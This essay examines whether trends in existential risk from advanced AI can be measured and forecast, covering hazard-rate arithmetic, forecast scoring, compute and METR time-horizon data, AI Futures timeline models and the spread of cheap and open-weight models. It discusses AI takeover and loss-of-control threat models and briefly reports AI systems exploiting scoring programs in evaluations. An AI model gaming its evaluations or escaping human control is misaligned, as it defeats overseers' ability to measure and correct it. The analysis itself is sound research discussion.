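# Whether trends in existential risk from advanced AI can be measured and forecast

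## What a trend in existential risk would be

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups the ways this could happen by cause. People might misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons. AI systems might pursue aims that their makers never intended. Institutions might also come to depend on AI so heavily that humans gradually lose control without anyone having chosen to give it up.

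Many people who build or study AI think that existential risk from advanced AI is rising, and some think it has risen suddenly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which outcomes and period they mean, and on whether they are describing the danger itself or only people's opinion of it.

### The outcomes in question

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Besides extinction, his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches advanced technology in a form that is flawed beyond repair.

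Writers on AI mostly work with three endpoints, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines. Extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way of regaining it, even if people stay numerous and rich. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord pictured collapse as a ruined Earth on which humans forage forever, and disempowerment as a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

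*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes to reserve the term "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction anyway. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds extinction alone a poor definition, since the universe will eventually become uninhabitable and humanity will die out whatever anyone does. The catastrophe would be dying out early. Her point makes little difference to a forecast that ends in 2100. The narrower definition has a practical advantage, because observers can't see whether a collapse is permanent. A society that hasn't recovered by some date may still recover later, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so a claim of irreversible collapse always needs an argument in addition to the observed damage.

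Partly for that reason, forecasters often ask about something else. The wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is typical: it counts as a global catastrophe if, within five years, more than 10% of those living at the outset have died. At today's population that means over 800 million deaths, and it would still leave billions of survivors who might rebuild. (Grey and Segerie also draw a line near 10%, but they count people affected, which is a much lower bar than people dead.) Sienicki and Sienicki give an identity that connects a catastrophe of this kind to existential risk:

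P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 5% and the chance of never recovering from it is 10%. The first term is then 0.5%. The second term mainly covers gradual disempowerment in which nobody dies, which a survey about mass deaths does not measure at all. The surveyed probability could therefore double with little change in existential risk, if societies became better at recovering. Existential risk could also rise without any change in the surveyed probability.

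### Annual and cumulative risk

Annual risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens before a stated date. Almost every published figure is for cumulative risk, although almost every claim about a trend is really about annual risk.

To get from one to the other, multiply together the chances of surviving each year. When the annual risks h₁, h₂, … hₙ are small, the result is very close to

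P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

where P is the cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the continuous version of this formula and call the yearly quantity the hazard rate.

An unchanged estimate of the risk by 2100 implies a higher annual risk as 2100 approaches. Suppose someone estimates at the end of 2026 that the risk by 2100 is 10%. The annual risks over the remaining 74 years must add up to −ln(0.9), or 0.105, so if they are all equal, each is about 0.14%. If the same person still estimates 10% at the end of 2050, only 50 years remain, and the implied annual risk is about 0.21%, or about 50% higher. If the annual risk had stayed at 0.14%, the 2050 estimate should have been 6.9%.

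The opposite mistake is just as easy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the median expert, asked to assume rapid AI progress, put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That looks like a rising series, but cumulative risk can't fall as the end date moves out. Spread over the years in between, the figures come to roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. (This is only a rough reading, as the medians for different dates need not belong to the same person.)

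Assuming equal annual risks is convenient, but it is a stronger assumption than it looks. The same 10% by 2100 could also come from ten years at a little over 1% each, followed by no risk. A constant 0.14% a year would mean a 76% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if the annual risks over the whole future have a finite sum, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year.

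### The risk, the estimate and the driver

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) counts at least four senses of the word "risk" in use, including the cause of an unwanted event and the expected loss, which is the event's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Loose use of the word weakens arguments about trends when people confuse the risk itself with estimates of it or with its supposed drivers or indicators. A driver is something claimed to make the risk rise, such as more computing power or cheaper access to AI models. An indicator is a measurable sign of the risk, such as a test score or a count of incidents.

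Estimates can change when little has happened in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week debate in spring 2023 among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The more worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The danger itself is unlikely to have fallen by a fifth in two months. Survey averages can also change for other reasons, such as new respondents or a reworded question.

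The drivers of risk can rise while the risk itself falls, if safeguards improve faster. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They add that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate.

The risk itself is a probability, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish two notions of probability in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of attempts to quantify existential risks. One is how often something happens over many trials, and the other is a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Extinction has no observed frequency, so most of the field uses degrees of belief. Bostrom (2013) defines the relevant probability as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would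 have given the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if none does.

The risk from AI can rise because developers have built something more dangerous, or because researchers have learned that existing systems were more dangerous than they thought. In the second case, the risk rises as it does when you hear a growl from a cave you were about to enter, although the lion was there all along. The world has become more hazardous only in the first case, which makes a trend in risk hard to interpret.

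Ignorance also adds to the risk directly. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. Bostrom argues that this kind of error often accounts for most of the risk when the risk looks tiny and the technology is new. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, to distinguish it from chance variation.

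### Risks that last and risks of passing through

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition lasts, from step risks, which come from moving out of one condition into another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. As long as nobody can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The total danger from a step risk need not depend on how long the move takes, and the Forum entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of this kind of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls step risks "transition risks".

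Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to surgery for severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk every day, and it accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk in one afternoon, but if it goes well, the daily risk afterward is low. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually and across many systems rather than being launched at a single moment.

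A transition risk may not appear as a steady trend. If the move to superintelligence happens within one year and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the annual risk from this source is zero before that year, 10% during it, and zero afterwards if no catastrophe occurs. Decades without a catastrophe before the transition would not help anyone estimate that 10%.

Nobody knows in advance which year the transition will come, so an observer today has to spread the risk over many possible years. The risk in a given year is the chance that the transition comes that year multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong. With a 2% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of failure, the annual risk is 0.2%. If surprising progress raises the chance of arrival to 6%, the annual risk triples to 0.6%, although the transition is no more dangerous than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model in which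 each dangerous technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. In that model, faster progress brings disaster forward without making it more likely to happen eventually. They also consider the case in which haste itself adds danger. A person who says that quick progress has raised the risk could mean that disaster may come sooner or that it is more likely to happen at all, and these claims call for different evidence.

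Differences in expected timing also explain some of the disagreement in the 2023 exercise. The worried group ended at 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes that included big falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The broader set of outcomes accounts for part of that convergence, but the Forecasting Research Institute also found that the worried group placed most of its probability in this century while the sceptics spread theirs out.

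### Measuring, forecasting and keeping score

Measuring something requires a definition that different observers would apply in the same way and a procedure whose results they can check against the thing itself. A probability is harder to measure than a temperature because no single outcome reveals it. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a 1% chance might take at least a thousand trials. Telling an annual risk of 0.14% from one of 0.21%, by the usual statistical standards, would take more than twenty thousand years of records. Extinction could happen only once, so its probability can't be estimated from repeated cases.

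Forecasting a risk requires less than measuring it. A forecaster needs a question with a date and a clear rule for settling the answer, and then states a probability. Nobody has to observe the probability itself, but others can check the forecaster's record over many questions.

One such check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't),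 averaged over all questions. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under either rule, forecasters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. The two rules treat rare events very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
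|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%, whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster who nearly ruled out an event that then occurred. But forecasts of human extinction could only ever be scored if extinction did not happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. The lower forecast would therefore always score better, whatever the true risk was. Assessments of existential risk can also change the risk, as Beard and colleagues observe. A warning that frightens governments into acting may later look like a bad forecast.

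### Where the views part

Some people who think the risk is rising point to the growing capability of AI systems. Others worry more about cheaper and wider access, which puts a given capability in more hands. Both groups expect a gradual rise, while a third expects sudden jumps. To put numbers on the risk, some people pool the judgements of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments), while others break the risk into parts and model each one. Critics of both methods say that AI catastrophe has no reference class, meaning no set of past cases from which to estimate it, and that the resulting figures are too unreliable to guide policy.

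Much of the dispute is about whether test scores and incident counts rise and fall with the risk, and whether skill at forecasting next year's events applies to an unprecedented event. Forecasters of nuclear war have faced the second problem for decades, with almost no events to count. Climate forecasters, by contrast, have had long records and well-tested physics.

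## The view that growing AI capability is raising the risk

One case for a rising risk starts from the growth in what AI systems can do. Set out step by step, it runs like this:

1. The inputs to AI, above all computing power, grow steadily from year to year.
2. Capability follows the inputs. Developers with more computing power and better methods produce systems that do harder work with less help.
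3. A more capable and more independent system can do more damage, whether somebody misuses it or it pursues aims its makers never intended.
4. Safeguards improve more slowly. They include alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and also security and human oversight.
5. So the risk rises.

People who hold this view now often attach near-term dates to the risk. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz, a commentator, thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control over its future during 2027. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it that year. Both men combine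 a forecast of capability with a judgement about safeguards, and nearly all the data concern the forecast.

### Computing power

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to the research group Epoch AI. *AI chips* describes Epoch AI's sales database, which its staff compile from financial reports, company disclosures and other sources. To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100s.

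Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. It appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia starts recording sales of its next generation of chips.

Those figures are for new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of all the chips in the world had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity for running agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold. How fast agents run depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its raw speed. Epoch AI's newer index counts all three, and recent chips do better on it.

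Chip sales indicate how much computing power the whole industry could use, but not how much went into any one model. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

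Capability has not risen in fixed proportion to any of this. Epoch AI also keeps a capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. In data running to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in chip sales was slowing at about that time, but developers were changing their methods. They began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A forecast based on chip counts alone would have missed the acceleration. AI systems may now be adding to the pace by speeding up AI research, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)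 concluded from mostly redacted evidence.

None of this weakens the argument much, since it depends only on the combined inputs continuing to grow. But it does mean the inputs are a poor gauge of capability, which must be measured separately.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Forecasters use the time horizon more than any other measure. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

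METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For some tasks nobody has a reliable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. The version of the test METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

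Each AI system then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the system got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program, and they rescore those. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon for any success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is h(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

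*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays figures giving GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a success curve with a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have about a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. GPT-5's actual results were also less even than the smooth curve suggests. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

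These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The people in the comparison are also new to the task, and someone who knows the project would be quicker. The tasks are tidier than most real work, too. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

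The error bars are wide and have been getting wider. METR computes them by redrawing its tasks and attempts at random many times and repeating the calculation. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper ends are so high because the test has few tasks long enough to make the strongest systems fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

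In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that AI systems remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For instance, when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

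The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the long run and 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor changes all the horizons by that factor but doesn't affect their growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the error depended on task length, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

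A doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, and rises fairly evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. So part of the long-run trend comes from a range where progress was easier, but the growth since systems passed 30 minutes is harder to explain this way.

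### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, take a starting horizon h, a target horizon H and a doubling time d. If growth stays exponential, the wait is

d × log₂(H/h)

The projection starts from Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings away, and a year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings away. The dates below use METR's two doubling times and a third that falls between them, the four months that press accounts often give.

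| Doubling time | 50% success on a month-long task | 50% success on a year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the month-long target by 13 months and the year-long target by more than two years. The starting point also matters. With a four-month doubling time, the month-long target falls anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027 across Opus 4.6's error bar. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about ten months, if the gap between the two horizons is as large as it was for GPT-5. Errors in the doubling time dominate any long-range forecast because they grow with the distance to the target, while errors in the starting point shift both targets by the same amount.

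All this assumes that growth stays exponential. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential early on, and METR saw no sign of levelling off from which to estimate a ceiling.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026. The longest horizon then was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster rate continued, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The jump from five to 12 hours would imply a doubling time of under two months, but the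 error bars are so wide that two models provide little evidence about the rate.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, Todd included, had expected too little, while leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives during 2027, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical predictions was at 65% of the pace they had expected, and later at about 75%.

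### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, maintains the most detailed public model of this kind. The model forecasts when certain kinds of AI will exist, including an "automated coder", a system so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. It projects effective compute from trends in chips, research staff and software, with growth speeding up as AI takes over part of the research. The original version used METR's data to estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute, set the horizon an automated coder would need, and calculated when AI would reach it. Small changes in the trend shifted that date considerably. AI Futures Project's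 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the horizon's assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, which was one reason Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to think that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two. The first is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the table above, moving the target from a month to a year delays the date by 10 to 23 months. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and different answers lead to vastly different dates.

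They kept time horizons as one of three methods but gave more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they track the speed-up minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder exists. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and ends in May 2028.

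This solves the problem of choosing a target, since a speed-up of 20 is easier to connect with full automation than a task of some particular length, but the starting point is less certain. Kokotajlo used a speed-up of 1.04 as a rough lower bound, taken from the low end of a METR study whose results METR itself thought were too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, starting from 1.04 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder to spring 2030, while starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

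Their third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counted as a reason for more confidence. I would find this agreement more convincing if the methods had separate authors.

The same few people used their judgement to choose the inputs to each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that supported what they already believed.

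After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that below 50% and warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

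The model forecasts when a capability will arrive. As with any transition risk, the chance that its arrival goes badly is a separate estimate, which depends on safeguards.

### Whether safeguards lag

The claim that safeguards improve more slowly than capability is the weakest step in the argument, because it compares two rates and only capability has data over time. Lifland and colleagues write in their November update that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. These are informed judgements about the state of safeguards, but neither comes with measurements over time to compare with chip sales or time horizons. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no agreed scale for measuring control.

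The risk from AI can rise even while safeguards improve quickly. Suppose the number of occasions on which an AI agent could do serious harm grows 4.6-fold in a year, in line with the capacity to run agents. If safeguards fail on one in 1,000 of those occasions today, they must fail on only one in 4,600 a year from now to hold the number of failures steady. If each failure also does more damage because the agents are more capable, safeguards would have to improve even more to keep the risk from rising. Nobody has published the failure rates needed to tell whether safeguards are keeping up.

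A better reason to expect a lag comes from how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm. One such task is giving a system the aims its developers intended, so AI may improve at building more capable systems sooner than at making them safe. METR's November results fit this concern, since the AI systems did poorly at designing tests of AI systems, which is part of safety work. They were improving at it, though, so the lag need not last.

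There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or they may have targeted companies instead of households. Three months of polling can't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides no evidence about loss of control over AI.

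The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest expert assessment of the risk that people lose control of AI. It finds that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it would be so severe that it deserves attention even at a modest probability. The report came out in February 2026, so it does not cover systems released later that year.

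If that finding was right, AI systems still could not cause this particular catastrophe after years of rapid growth in computing power and time horizons. Such growth raises the risk by bringing closer the day when some system can cause it.

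## The view that cheaper and wider access is raising the risk

The risk might keep rising even if developers stopped improving their best AI systems. Those systems' existing capabilities would still spread from a few developers to many users, a process usually called diffusion. Every year more people could afford systems with a given capability, and more could run them on their own machines, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. With enough users, somebody would eventually cause a catastrophe, on purpose or through carelessness.

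The argument applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If an AI system is unable to escape human control, it won't escape however many people use it. But some people have long wanted to kill huge numbers of people, and they have mostly lacked the means.

### The vulnerable world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. He thinks secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but he thinks there would have been enough extortionists, nihilists and merely curious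 people to destroy many.

Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop a determined small group within their borders or solve global problems together. People's motives also vary enormously, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

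He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. That is closer to a global catastrophe than an existential one.

A capability can threaten civilisation without reaching everyone. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so groups willing to try have existed.

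### The arithmetic and its assumptions

Suppose N people have access to a dangerous capability, and each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The annual risk is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100,000, the annual risk is about 1% with 1,000 people and 63% with 100,000. When the risk is small, doubling the number of people doubles it. If access stopped spreading, the annual risk would level off, but the cumulative risk would keep growing. With 1,000 people, it would reach 39% after 50 years.

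The formula gives everyone the same p, which hardly affects the answer if people differ but gain access at random. In practice, the order in which people gain access matters. A laboratory that vets its staff carefully could give a thousand people access at very little risk. A well-funded terrorist group might acquire a capability early by hiring experts, in which case later spread to the general public would add less danger than the formula implies.

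Assuming that users' risks are independent is a bigger problem, because much of the uncertainty is about the technology itself, which is the same for everybody. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the capability can't cause a catastrophe whoever has it, and a 10% chance that each user has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. The average p is still one in 100,000, but once access is wide, the overall risk is very different from what it would be if users' risks were independent.

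| People with access | Annual risk if p is known and independent | Annual risk if the technology may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

In the last column the risk can never exceed 10%, because that is the chance that the technology is dangerous at all.

Bostrom's assumptions also imply that the risk rises more slowly as access widens. If a technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that one person could kill one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone alive. Reaching his threshold of 15% of today's population would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers, respectively. Each tenfold increase in attackers therefore adds about the same amount to the risk. For this reason, Bostrom estimates that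 halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, and he concludes that trying to change people's motives would not help much. By the same reasoning, once a fair number of willing people have access, doubling their number adds little, because most of the danger comes from the first few.

The value of p also depends on several steps. Somebody has to want the catastrophe, acquire the skill, get the materials, avoid arrest and overcome the remaining defences. If each step has a one in ten chance, p is one in 100,000. An AI system that made the skill certain would raise p tenfold and leave the other four obstacles in place. Defences can lower p even as N grows. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when protection becomes affordable. For the worst cases he considers a far more drastic defence, in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras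 and microphones that report suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ever smaller groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in technology think guns, germs, hacking and the like are driving such a trend, but he has yet to see anyone produce a data series showing it. His objection applies to the harm, while the spread of access to AI is much better documented.

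### How quickly access is spreading

The cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games over three years. In early 2025, an OpenAI model in the o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

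The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. A newly dangerous capability would therefore become cheap sooner than it would at the average rate.

Other estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of about threefold a year on a difficult mathematics test, and others of up to 1,000-fold. Tests are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, which includes failed attempts and human checking. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected to Roodman and Bye that AI companies running at a loss are subsidising their users, so some of the fall in price may not reflect better technology.

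Price mainly affects how often people can try something. If prices fall at the average rate, a hacker who could afford one attempt this year could afford 13 next year. But a cheap model is of limited use to an attacker if its developer monitors requests and refuses the dangerous ones. Open-weight models remove that obstacle because anyone can download and run them.

Analysts measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when the best closed model first reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most advanced open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability may be wider. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch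 AI's index of cyber skills, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

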